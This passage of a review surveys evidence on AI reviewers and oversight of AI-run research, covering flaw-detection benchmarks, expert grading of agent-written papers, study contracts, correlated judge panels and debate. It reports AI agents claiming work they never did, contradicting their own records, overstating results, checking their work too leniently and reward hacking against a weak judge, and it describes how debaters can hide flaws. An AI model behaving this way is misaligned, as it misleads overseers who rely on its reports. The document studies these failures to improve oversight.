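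Claude Code had access to the cited papers but never retrieved one, even with the detailed instructions. Skepthical, a reviewer that Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, has to retrieve and read them. It caught 47% of the misreported citations in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. An overseer should therefore make such checks a required part of the process.

In the previous section's example, half of all papers contain a serious flaw. If an AI reviewer notices the flaw in 70% of the papers that have it and never reports it by mistake, a review that doesn't mention the flaw lowers the chance that the paper has it from 50% to 23%. If a human reviewer notices it in only 30% of those papers and also never reports it by mistake, the chance falls only to 41%. But if the flaw is an omission that no system can spot, an AI review leaves the chance at 50%.

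### Choosing between two designs

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can judge how a flaw affects an experiment. They reconstructed experiment plans from prominent machine-learning papers, then used AI to introduce one methodological flaw into a copy of each plan. The flaw might give one method more tuning than its rival or let test data leak into training. A typical plan was about 1,050 words long, and the edit changed 2% of the text. The models saw both versions and had to pick the sounder one.

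Each of the 1,858 pairs appeared in both orders, and a model got credit only if it was right both times. Random guessing would score 25%. A model that always picked the first design would score zero, even though half of its individual choices would be right. The best models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, scored about 78%. Fable 5 declined to answer 8% of the pairs, and its score uses Opus 5's answers for those. The pairs were harder than average because the researchers had removed many that were easy for other models.

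Some models' choices depended heavily on which design they read first. Claude Opus 4.6 made the right choice 66% of the time but was right in both orders for only 43% of pairs, so for another 46% it was right in only one order. For the best models, this happened with about one pair in six. Models usually did better when they read the sound design first. Ebadian and colleagues suspect that reading the flawed version first distorts how a model judges the sound one, but they have no firm explanation. An overseer can guard against the problem by asking again with the order reversed and ignoring any answer that changes.

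When Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, its explanation for the right choice identified the flaw 92% of the time, so these inconsistent answers were not just lucky guesses. In one case, a model described a design's exclusion of failures from a win-rate calculation as a flaw, then as a strength when the designs appeared in the opposite order.

Models that chose the flawed design often gave it credit for being specific, transparent or conventional. One flawed design leaked information that the method should not have had. A model noticed the leak but preferred this design because it disclosed the leak, while the sound design didn't specify the procedure. Another flawed design won because it followed common practice in its field. Rewarding these qualities is a serious weakness in a reviewer of AI research, since a language model can easily write specific, conventional prose about an unsound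 experiment.

The answer key has flaws too. People with graduate training in machine learning checked 210 pairs, a sample weighted toward those that strong models had failed. After adjusting for this weighting, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the pairs are valid (range 81% to 91%). Of the 79 checked pairs that three strong models had all failed, only 66% were valid, so some of the models' apparent mistakes are probably mistakes in the key. In most of the rejected pairs, the checkers agreed that the edit changed the method but not that it clearly made the experiment worse, which suggests that experts can't always say which of two designs is better, even when they differ in a single known way.

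An overseer will usually have only one design, with no sound version to compare it with. When the models scored each design separately, Opus 5 did best, giving the sound version the higher score 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Every model did 4 to 19 percentage points worse than when it saw the designs side by side.

### Approving or rejecting a proposal

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell if a research proposal is sound, showing them one proposal at a time. The proposals come from 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and each gives a paper's hypothesis and experimental plan without the results. A proposal counted as sound if the conference's reviewers had given the paper high marks for soundness, and as weak if they had given it low marks. The benchmark leaves out papers with middling marks.

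The ICLR reviewers had seen the results as well as the plan, so their marks are an imperfect answer key. Twelve machine-learning researchers therefore judged 327 of the proposals from the plan alone, as a second answer key. The table shows the average approval rates of twelve AI models under each key.

| Answer key | Instructions | Weak proposals approved | Sound proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|
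| ICLR reviewers (1,099 proposals) | Standard | 74% | 92% |
| ICLR reviewers (1,099 proposals) | Strict | 20% | 36% |
| Researchers who saw only the plan (327 proposals) | Standard | 65% | 91% |
| Researchers who saw only the plan (327 proposals) | Strict | 15% | 33% |

Under the strict instructions, which were to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong, the models approved far fewer weak proposals but also rejected most of the sound ones.

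Approval under the standard instructions is very weak evidence that a proposal is sound, because sound proposals received it only 1.24 times as often as weak ones. If one proposal in five is sound, approval raises the chance that a given proposal is sound from 20% to 24%, or to 31% with the strict instructions. A rejection under the standard instructions is more informative, because it lowers that chance to about 7%. Similarly, when people forecast whether studies would replicate, their pessimistic forecasts were much more reliable than their optimistic ones.

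Models differ widely in accuracy, which averages don't show. With the strict instructions, GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal, while Claude Opus 4.6 approved 66% of the sound ones and 28% of the weak ones, which was better than it did with the standard instructions. Newer models would probably do better still, since Opus 5 scored 78% in *Tampered ML* and Opus 4.6 only 43%.

### When the experts disagree

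The reference answers for judging AI reviewers are least reliable when the question is which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and four researchers scored each one independently. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared preferences across the two pairs to measure agreement between people who had not talked to each other.

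Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, about what chance would produce, and afterwards they agreed 49% of the time. Agreement rose only for judgements that researchers reported making with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. Each of those two figures rests on about 70 comparisons, so the rise could easily be due to chance. Baig and colleagues emphasise an increase from 53% to 68%, but 6 of those 15 percentage points come from counting only the confident judgements and were present before any discussion.

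The final test used 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher had strong confidence and gave scores at least two points apart. The other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Every other model was within the range expected from chance for 92 pairs, about 40% to 60%. The comparison somewhat favours the researchers, because only they had discussed the proposals.

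Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance at predicting what these researchers prefer, even though both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Better performance on general tests has therefore not reliably made models better at this task.

The models' scores were lowered by a known bias toward proposals that directly answered the question that had prompted them, which the models gave too much weight despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions but, judging by its overall score of 60%, on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

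Transcripts of the discussions suggest that better reviewing could remove some of the disagreement. About 23% of the disagreements came from misreading or from confusing text, which more careful reading and writing could fix. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as whether a technique would work in new situations, and experiments could settle some of those. But 21% came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility, where no answer key could show that either researcher was wrong.

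### Forty-five scientists check the reviews

Experts can also judge each criticism in a review separately instead of giving one verdict on a whole paper. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists in the relevant fields spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and others from three AI models, which could also read the supplementary files and code. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct and significant, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

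| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human on each paper | 92% | 48% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |

The AI models were wrong more often than the top-rated human, but their correct criticisms were more often significant. The comparison is probably biased in the models' favor, because each model could make at most five criticisms, while the human reviewers averaged almost nine. A reviewer limited to five will leave out minor points.

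These results also help fill the gap that Litvak left. At GPT-5.2's rate, about 700 of 5,000 criticisms (five for each of 1,000 papers) would be wrong or unclear. But the experts' judgements were an imperfect standard, since two scientists rating the same criticism agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct and only 60% of the time on how significant it was.

Human and AI reviewers missed different things. The three models together raised only 59% of the human criticisms that had received full marks. Of the AI criticisms, 26% were ones that no human reviewer had raised, and 82% of those were correct. The models commented on the same part of a paper as 83% of the human criticisms but made the same point as only 46%.

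According to Kim and colleagues, most of the incorrect AI criticisms arose because the models didn't know a subfield's conventions, lost track of material spread across long papers and supplementary files, or treated minor issues as serious. Nguyen and colleagues found that people and AI concentrate on different problems. In their sample, human reviewers wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about novelty and other questions about the whole paper.

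### Finding a flaw and weighing it

A planted error usually leaves a false statement or a contradiction that a reviewer can point to. To judge whether the evidence supports a claim, the reviewer also has to work out how each flaw affects the conclusion. Suppose the trainer in the workshop study hands out the questionnaires and collects them with the employees' names on them. An AI reviewer might list this alongside a missing reference and ten other points. The missing reference doesn't affect the conclusion, but the employees may give the answers they think the trainer wants. If they do, lower scores don't show that prejudice fell.

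*Tampered ML* provides the clearest evidence that models can find a flaw without weighing it properly. The models often named the flaw but still chose the flawed design. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when Ebadian and colleagues told them that one design contained a flaw, and better still when they were also told the type of flaw.

AI reviewers are better at catching obvious flaws. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiment plainly failed to test the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. But the same model approved 35% of the proposals that ICLR reviewers had considered weak.

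Skill at one task also doesn't guarantee skill at the other. Opus 5 was one of the two best models on *Tampered ML* but scored near chance on *TASTE*. This contrast is weaker evidence, because *TASTE* partly tests judgments of importance and feasibility, and a model can disagree with researchers about those without being wrong.

An overseer should therefore ask narrow questions, because a broad one such as "Is this study sound?" encourages the AI reviewer to approve. Narrow questions include whether the person collecting the questionnaires could influence the answers, and whether the paper includes a statement that it reports every outcome measured. The second question would draw attention to the kind of omission that every system missed in Litvak's test. A list of questions covers only the flaws that somebody has thought of, though, and the overseer still has to weigh the answers.

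### What pooling different models gains

Pooling reviews from several models catches more errors. It raised the number caught from 71 to 93 in Litvak's test, and the detection rate from 71.6% to 83.3% when Nguyen and colleagues combined six models. The models need to differ, because Litvak found no additional errors by running the same model three times.

Combining AI reviewers helps less than it could because some errors are hard for every model, just as some are hard for every human reviewer. If Litvak's eleven systems had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, so together they would almost certainly have caught all 100. For the six models that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the same calculation predicts a combined detection rate of 99%, but the actual rate was 83%.

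Pooling also produces more comments to check. Litvak's eleven systems made 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper including duplicates, compared with 51 from GPT-5.5 alone. Most of the gain from pooling came from the first few systems, so an overseer would not need all eleven.

Combining human and AI reviewers may produce more varied criticisms than using several AI models. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms of the same paper, each from a different reviewer. Both criticisms made the same point in 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers, 5% of pairs from a human and an AI, and 3% of pairs from two humans. Human reviewers listed more criticisms, which explains part of the difference, because any two items from longer lists are less likely to match.

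Pooling is less useful for verdicts than for lists of flaws. An overseer can check each item in a combined list and discard the wrong ones. Combining yes-or-no verdicts requires a vote, which does not correct a bias that most of the voters share. With the standard instructions in *SoundnessBench*, nine of the twelve models each approved more than 70% of the weak proposals. The average approval rate was 74%, so a majority vote would have approved at least 48% of the weak proposals, however the models' mistakes were distributed.

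## What experts find when they examine research done by AI agents

Most of the reviewers described so far judged short proposals, papers with planted errors or manuscripts they read in a few hours. A harder test is to give an AI agent a real research question and have experts in the subject examine the results. In several such tests in 2025 and 2026, the experts found competent engineering and mostly correct calculations, but the evidence often did not support the agents' conclusions.

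### Graded by people who had answered the question

Kirgis and colleagues call their version a *shadow evaluation*. They gave an agent a research question from a paper that was not yet public, so it couldn't look up the answer. They then asked the paper's authors, who had spent months on the same problem, to grade the agent's work as a conference submission.

One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect changes in the data reaching a tabular model (one that makes predictions from tables). Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model and a separate budget for experiments.

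| Score | Personas paper | Tabular paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents handled the engineering almost without help. They repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that they would get stuck on errors they could not fix. The logs showed no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a stronger conclusion. The failures were mostly failures of judgement, and Kirgis and colleagues sort them into five kinds:

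- The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires. They dropped reasonable ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data.
- When a result was weak, they added caveats or narrowed the claim instead of designing a better experiment.
- They rarely started again. The tabular agent rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours and never changed direction in the 110 hours that remained.
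- They managed their resources badly, and both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.
- They gradually stopped following instructions. Both papers were over the conference's page limit, which alone would have led to rejection.

After its own detectors failed, the tabular agent concluded that no signal inside the model could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". The conclusion is much broader than the finding that the agent's own detectors failed, though it may sound modest because it is a negative result.

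AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections while the agents were still writing. One pointed out that six hand-designed statistics could not establish that the approach had no advantage. But the reviews mixed the fatal problems with many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. Both agents also emphasized that a lenient outside tool had recommended accepting early drafts. The agents' own review process never recommended acceptance, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

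Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Such biases could have lowered a paper's score by a point or two, but they hardly explain the objection to the tabular agent's conclusion, since an AI reviewer raised the same objection. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model made most of the same mistakes, though it did find a dataset with a real change.

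### A result that can be measured

The graders' preferences matter less when the result is a number. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had not been exposed to. The human method has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Fable 5's score may be a poor measure of its ability because, according to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic had deliberately limited what that model could do in frontier AI research. Two newer models, which had already been exposed to the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

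The agents' write-ups overstated these results, and Owen and Bye subtitled their article "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Epoch AI could see the exaggeration because it had a human result for comparison. An overseer with a new question and no such result could rerun the agent's program and measure the gain, but would not know whether a much larger gain was possible.

### Where the accuracy drops

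Kosmos, an AI scientist built by Edison Scientific, analyses a dataset for up to 12 hours and writes reports in which every statement cites either a paper or the code behind it. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had scientists check 102 statements from three of the system's reports without seeing the code or the citations. A statement counted as accurate if the scientist could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature.

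| Type of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 (85.5%) |
| Literature | 23 of 28 (82.1%) |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |
| All | 81 of 102 (79.4%) |

(The counts follow from the published percentages.)

The overall figure of 79.4% overstates accuracy for the part readers usually want, the synthesis, where results are interpreted and statements were less accurate. If a conclusion depends on one statement of each of the three types, and their errors are independent, all three will be accurate only about 41% of the time. The synthesis figure is based on just 19 statements, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The developers also chose the reports that were evaluated.

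In an outside audit, *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) tested three Kosmos hypotheses about radiation biology by comparing the genes Kosmos had picked with thousands of random gene sets from the same data. One hypothesis, which Kosmos had presented as an interesting discovery, was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes would respond more strongly to radiation. The correlation across four cell lines was −0.40, and 76% of random gene sets gave one at least as strong. With only four cell lines, even a perfect rank correlation would have a p-value of 0.083, above the usual 0.05 threshold, so these data could not have supported the claim by that standard. They can't refute it either, although Nusrat and Nusrat call it false.

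They rated a second hypothesis, a 12-gene score for predicting the return of prostate cancer, as uncertain. The third involved two genes, one of which predicted no better than chance. They counted the other, CDO1, as the one clear success because only 0.39% of random genes predicted the cells' response as well. But this evidence is weaker if Kosmos found CDO1 by searching the same data, since about 80 genes in a set of 20,000 would do as well. Only new data could show whether CDO1's result was due to chance.

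### Papers checked against scientists' conditions

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test that used lists of conditions instead of overall grades. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and stated what each would have to establish to succeed. An AI model turned their answers into detailed rubrics, which the scientists corrected. Nine agents then attempted all 15 follow-ups, with access to the conditions and no time limit.

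The rubrics covered integrity (for example, whether the reported numbers match the logs), completeness, and whether the work met the scientist's standard.

| Condition | Papers that passed every item | Papers that passed at least 90% of items |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 21 of 135 | 31 of 135 |
| Completeness | 1 of 135 | 15 of 135 |
| Scientist's standard | 0 of 135 | 12 of 135 |

The result was zero partly because one failed item fails the whole paper. If a rubric had 50 items and an agent passed each with 98% probability, it would pass all of them only 36% of the time. But most papers also failed the looser test. The most common integrity problems were mismatches between the paper and its code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the records (85) and claims of work the agent never did (68).

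Newer models did much better on integrity. Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 failed on all 15 papers, but Opus 5.5 passed on four, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and GPT-6 Astra on eleven. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its lead may be partly due to bias towards its own work.

Nine of the 15 papers by Opus 4.8 claimed work that the agent had not done, but Kirgis and colleagues found no such claims in their two final papers by the same model. This may be because their lead agent had instructions to double-check its helper agents. The lead agent caught five invented or misreported results before they reached the final draft.

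An agent's check of its own work helps only if it doesn't repeat the mistake it is meant to catch. Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then wrote a second program to confirm that everything had finished, but this program used the launcher's list instead of the original plan, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete and missed the omission. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts and found overly lenient self-checking in 58.

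### How sound parts lend credit to unsound ones

The eight levels of checks that Ding and colleagues describe help explain why such papers can be convincing. The tabular agent concluded, for example, that no signal inside the model can detect changed data. The table shows one way to divide such a claim into parts and match each part with the strongest check usually available.

| Part of the claim | Strongest usual check | Level |
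|---|---|---|
| Each signal's formula has the stated mathematical properties | Proof assistant | 1 |
| The program calculates the signals correctly | Software tests | 2 |
| The signals miss changes that the agent simulated | Rerunning the simulation | 3 |
| Earlier papers found what the agent says they found | Reading those papers | 4 |
| Success on simulated changes predicts success on real ones | A proxy score | 5 |
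| A few failures justify giving up on all such signals | Expert judgement | 6 |

The two lowest levels, agreement between agents and a model's opinion of its own work, would not settle any of these parts.

The agent could pass the first four checks and still be wrong, because the conclusion depends on the last row. Someone who reruns the code and gets the same figures has confirmed that the simulation produces the reported results, but has learned almost nothing about the last row. They may naturally trust the whole paper more, because careful code written by humans might suggest careful reasoning, although SCORE found that papers whose numbers reproduced were no more likely to replicate. That inference is even less safe for the agents in the shadow evaluations, which combined excellent engineering with poor judgement.

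One remedy is to tie the wording of a claim to the checks it has passed. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes a brain-imaging research platform that does this. If an effect appears in a first test, the agent may call it only an "exploratory signal". If the effect still appears under other reasonable analyses, the agent may report a result that holds under stated conditions. To claim that the effect generalises, the agent needs supporting data from outside the initial analysis, such as new participants or another site. Under these rules, the tabular agent could have reported that six signals failed on its data, but not that all such signals would fail.

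Even very demanding checks on an analysis don't settle how to interpret its results. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) proposes the PROOF Ladder, a scheme that reserves its top level for results that trusted outsiders have publicly confirmed they can regenerate with several AI agents. These results may still be wrong, according to the paper, because the observations could be corrupt or the agents could all introduce the same bug.

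### What a finished paper cannot reveal

Some problems leave no trace in the paper. Suppose an agent plans 24 training runs to test whether a method makes models more honest. Four go badly, and the agent drops them. The other 20 show an average gain of 3 points on an honesty test. If the four missing runs showed an average loss of 6 points, the average across all 24 is a gain of 1.5 points, half of what the paper reports. The code for the 20 runs still works, and every number in the paper matches their results. An agent can also switch to a different honesty test after seeing the results, or report only the model on which the method worked best.

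Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, argue that even a better reviewer cannot tell from a study's files alone whether the study followed its approved plan. For example, two studies could have identical files, with no test on a second dataset, when only one study's plan required that test. That study broke its plan, but a reviewer who sees only the files cannot tell which study it was.

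Developers often don't release the records that would help others check the research. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had public code, but only 38% had public execution logs or the random seeds needed to repeat a run. Developers disclosed how many attempts they made and how they selected results for 67% of the systems. The 67% figure is rough because a second person who classified ten of the systems agreed on this question only 60% of the time.

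### Plans fixed in advance

Waks and Glocker propose a *study contract*, a plan that a person approves before the agent starts and that the agent cannot change afterwards. It specifies the question, the data, the methods to compare, the measures, the full list of expected runs and the evidence each conclusion will need. In the honesty example, a program would compare the contract with the execution records and find only 20 of the 24 expected runs.

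This resembles preregistration, but a program does the comparison, so catching a discrepancy doesn't depend on reviewers, who missed one in the retracted study of best practices. A contract can also allow for surprises by stating which changes the agent may make and which need new approval.

The evidence for study contracts is thin so far. Waks and Glocker made eight pairs of study files, one clean and one with a single fault in each pair. Their program, which had the approved plans and a rule written for each fault, caught all eight faults and raised no false alarms. They also gave the files to eighteen AI models, without the contracts.

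| Type of fault | Models that flagged it, of 18 |
|---|---|
| Six faults that left a contradiction in the files | 16 to 18 for each |
| No statement of how the data were split | 2 |
| A required results file was missing | 1 |

The pattern resembles the earlier test in which every AI reviewer missed the same deleted statements. But here it was partly caused by the instructions, which said that missing evidence was not evidence of a defect and that the models should abstain when unsure. No model called a faulty study clean. The program also had the contract, which the models lacked, so the test doesn't show that the program is a better checker. A fair comparison would give the contract to both.

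Nobody has yet shown that contracts lead agents to do better research. An agent that earns credit for meeting its contract might propose studies so narrow that they could hardly fail. The approach also depends on execution records that the agent can't alter, so the overseer would have to collect them separately.

### Links from claims to evidence

Besides a contract that establishes what should have happened, an overseer needs a way to trace each conclusion back to the work that was done. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a research system called Xcientist that keeps links from sources to ideas, from ideas to the code that tested them, and from experiments to conclusions.

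Any of these links can break as the agent revises its work. Suppose an agent plans to add a component to an existing model but builds a replacement instead. The experiment may be sound, but it no longer shows that the addition helps. Wang and colleagues call this mismatch *claim drift* unless the agent corrects the description and the conclusion to match what it built.

They audited Xcientist and three other systems on three computing tasks. Adding up their counts gives these totals:

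| | Links checked | Confirmed mismatches | Could not be verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xcientist | 362 | 3 (1%) | 26 (7%) |
| Three other systems | 344 | 14 (4%) | 172 (50%) |

The main difference is in the last column. For the other systems, half of the links could not be checked from the surviving records, so nobody knows how many of those were sound. The audit is therefore good evidence that Xcientist's work is easier to check, but much weaker evidence that its claims are more often right. Xcientist's developers also ran the comparison themselves, and it measured the feature they had designed the system to have.

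Good records can also show which claims the evidence supports. In one task, Xcientist designed a memory system for AI agents that raised a standard accuracy score from 0.306 to 0.391 while using 64% less text. Tests of the system with some components removed were missing, so the records support the claim that the whole system works better, but not claims about which components are responsible.

Such records are practical on a large scale. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes a twelve-week experiment in which agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to their source files. Of the first laboratory's 62 agents, 20 openly corrected claims they had made in studies not yet published. Most of these experiments used small open language models, so anyone who doubted a file could rerun the experiment behind it. For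 a study of employees, the links would lead only to a file of questionnaire answers.

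## Debate, decomposition and generalisation when the judge cannot check the answer

Complete records can show an overseer what an AI agent did, but someone still has to judge whether the results support the conclusion. Researchers have proposed three ways to make that judgement more reliable. Two AI systems can debate the claim, people can split it into easier questions, or developers can train AI systems on questions with known answers and hope that the skill carries over. Each method has worked in some experiments, but nearly all of those experiments used questions whose answers the researchers knew and hid from the judge. When the question is open, each method depends at some step on a fact that nobody knows.

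### How research can look convincing and be wrong

Bowkis and colleagues explain why ordinary review may not be enough. They consider a developer that uses AI agents to study whether its next, more capable system is safe. The studies feed into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new system is not covertly pursuing a goal of its own. This assessment can be badly wrong even if the agents don't intend to deceive anyone.

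A developer can't safely test whether a possibly dangerous system misbehaves by giving it real power. Researchers therefore study substitutes, such as honesty tests, and someone has to judge what a good result implies about the system's behaviour elsewhere. If people share a bias in these judgements, as reviewers share one towards positive results, adding more reviewers won't remove it.

Training on human approval changes which errors remain. Suppose that 40 of an agent's 100 papers contain one error each, and that 20 of these errors are obvious and 20 are subtle. Reviewers catch 80% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so they catch 18 and miss 22. Training then removes 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, which leaves two obvious errors and 18 subtle ones. Reviewers now catch three or four errors and miss about 17. The papers have improved, but an overseer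 who counts the errors that reviewers report would think the agent had become five times as reliable, when undetected errors had fallen by only a quarter.

Undetected errors can also become more common, because a misleading answer sometimes wins approval more easily than a correct one. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one of Google's Gemini models to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever a weaker AI judge approved its solution. The judge's approval kept rising, but the share of correct solutions peaked and then fell. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. Kenton and colleagues detected it because they had the correct answers, which they had kept out of the training.

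Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons to expect errors in AI research to be harder to spot than errors in human research. Agents make mistakes that people rarely make, so reviewers may not look for them. For example, an agent might reveal a test's purpose to the model taking it by naming a file "scheming_test.py". Agents also produce more papers than people can read carefully, and they may come to use arguments that people can't follow. Agents' mistakes are probably more alike than people's, because agents share training data and often run on the same model.

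Shared mistakes do the most damage when someone combines many studies. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new system is safe but all rely on the same theory of how such systems behave. Similarly, suppose an overseer starts with even odds that the workshop reduces prejudice, and each of ten studies triples the odds. If the studies were independent, the odds would be 59,049 to 1. Now suppose all ten used the same questionnaire, and there is a 10% chance that it measures only which answers look good. If it does, the studies provide no evidence about prejudice and the odds are still even. Overall, the chance that the claim is false is therefore about 5%, and a hundred more studies with the same questionnaire would not lower it. An overseer who treated the studies as independent would be far too confident, even if every study reported its own data correctly.

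Bowkis and colleagues argue about what can go wrong but don't estimate how often it will. Experiments support some steps of their argument. In one, all 50 agents built on Claude Opus chose the same family of statistics. Nobody has measured the combined effect on a large body of AI research.

### What a panel of similar judges is worth

An overseer might hope to avoid such errors by asking many judges. How much this helps depends on how similar their mistakes are. Suppose each of n judges gives a score that misses the truth by an amount with variance σ², and any two judges' misses have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average miss is

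(σ² / n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Independent judges have a ρ of zero, so the average of m independent judges has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Twenty judges with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 20/10.5, or about 1.9, independent judges. A thousand are equivalent to about 2.0, because the equivalent number, m, can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. Five judges with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.8, so a small varied panel can outperform a large uniform one.

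In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine AI models from seven companies. The models read pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel of independent judges with the same individual accuracy. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

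The correct answers in this test were majority votes from 100 people per item, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar problem when ten models chose the better of two AI-written answers. Their errors had a correlation of 0.21, which made the ten models about as informative as 3.5 independent judges. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

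*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula is exact for average errors only if the judges' errors are equally variable. The formula also leaves out any bias that is the same for every claim. If all 20 judges score every paper 10 points too high, their average is also 10 points too high.

The bigger obstacle is that calculating ρ requires knowing which judgements were errors. On an open question, an overseer can see how often the judges agree but not how often they are wrong together. The overseer could estimate ρ from questions with known answers, but would have to assume that judges' mistakes are no more alike on open questions.

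### How a debate would go

*AI safety via debate* (2018) proposed using debate to help a limited judge decide harder questions. Two AI systems argue for different answers and try to expose flaws in each other's case, and a judge picks the winner. Developers can then train the systems to win. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than the truth, and that the judge needs to understand only the point that decides the argument.

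In a debate, a proposer argues that the workshop reduced prejudice by 6 points. A critic objects that the trainer collected the questionnaires, so employees may have written what the trainer wanted to read. The proposer replies that an assistant collected them in sealed envelopes. The judge can settle that point without knowing any statistics, by reading the study's records and ruling for the critic if they don't mention envelopes.

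Suppose the envelopes existed. The critic now argues that the workshop taught people which answers look good, and that they gave those answers even in private. The proposer disagrees. Nobody measured prejudice in any other way, so the fact needed to settle the dispute is missing, and the judge has to fall back on the same judgement that the debate was meant to improve. The debaters also cannot find out by arguing whether this particular result was luck, even if both correctly explain what a p-value of 0.035 means.

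A dishonest debater can also hide a flaw in a long argument. Suppose a proposer defends a false conclusion with 200 steps, one of which is wrong. The critic may be sure that a mistake exists but unable to find it. If the critic can challenge only one step and picks at random, it has a one in 200 chance of finding the mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, call this the obfuscated arguments problem and note that it arose in earlier experiments.

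In one proposed alternative, the critic assigns each step a probability of being right, and the proposer must then show that one of these probabilities is too high or too low. The critic can defeat an argument this way without finding the flaw. If it gives each of 200 steps a 99.5% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the whole argument has about a 37% chance of being right.

Some sound arguments lose too. If each step had a 99.95% chance of being right, the whole argument would have a 90% chance, but no judge of a prejudice study can tell 99.5% from 99.95%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee that an honest proposer can win only if the argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its steps don't overturn the conclusion. An unstable argument loses even if it is correct, which is the safer mistake when acting on a false claim does more harm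 than ignoring a true one. They later corrected an error in their main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

The proof also assumes that humans answer the simplest questions correctly. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* outlines a version that tolerates wrong answers to a small fraction of questions. It doesn't require knowing which questions people get wrong, but it does require knowing that the fraction is small, and no one knows that for questions such as whether a questionnaire measures prejudice. Even a small fraction could matter a great deal because, as Voudouris points out in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots.

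### What happened when people and models judged debates

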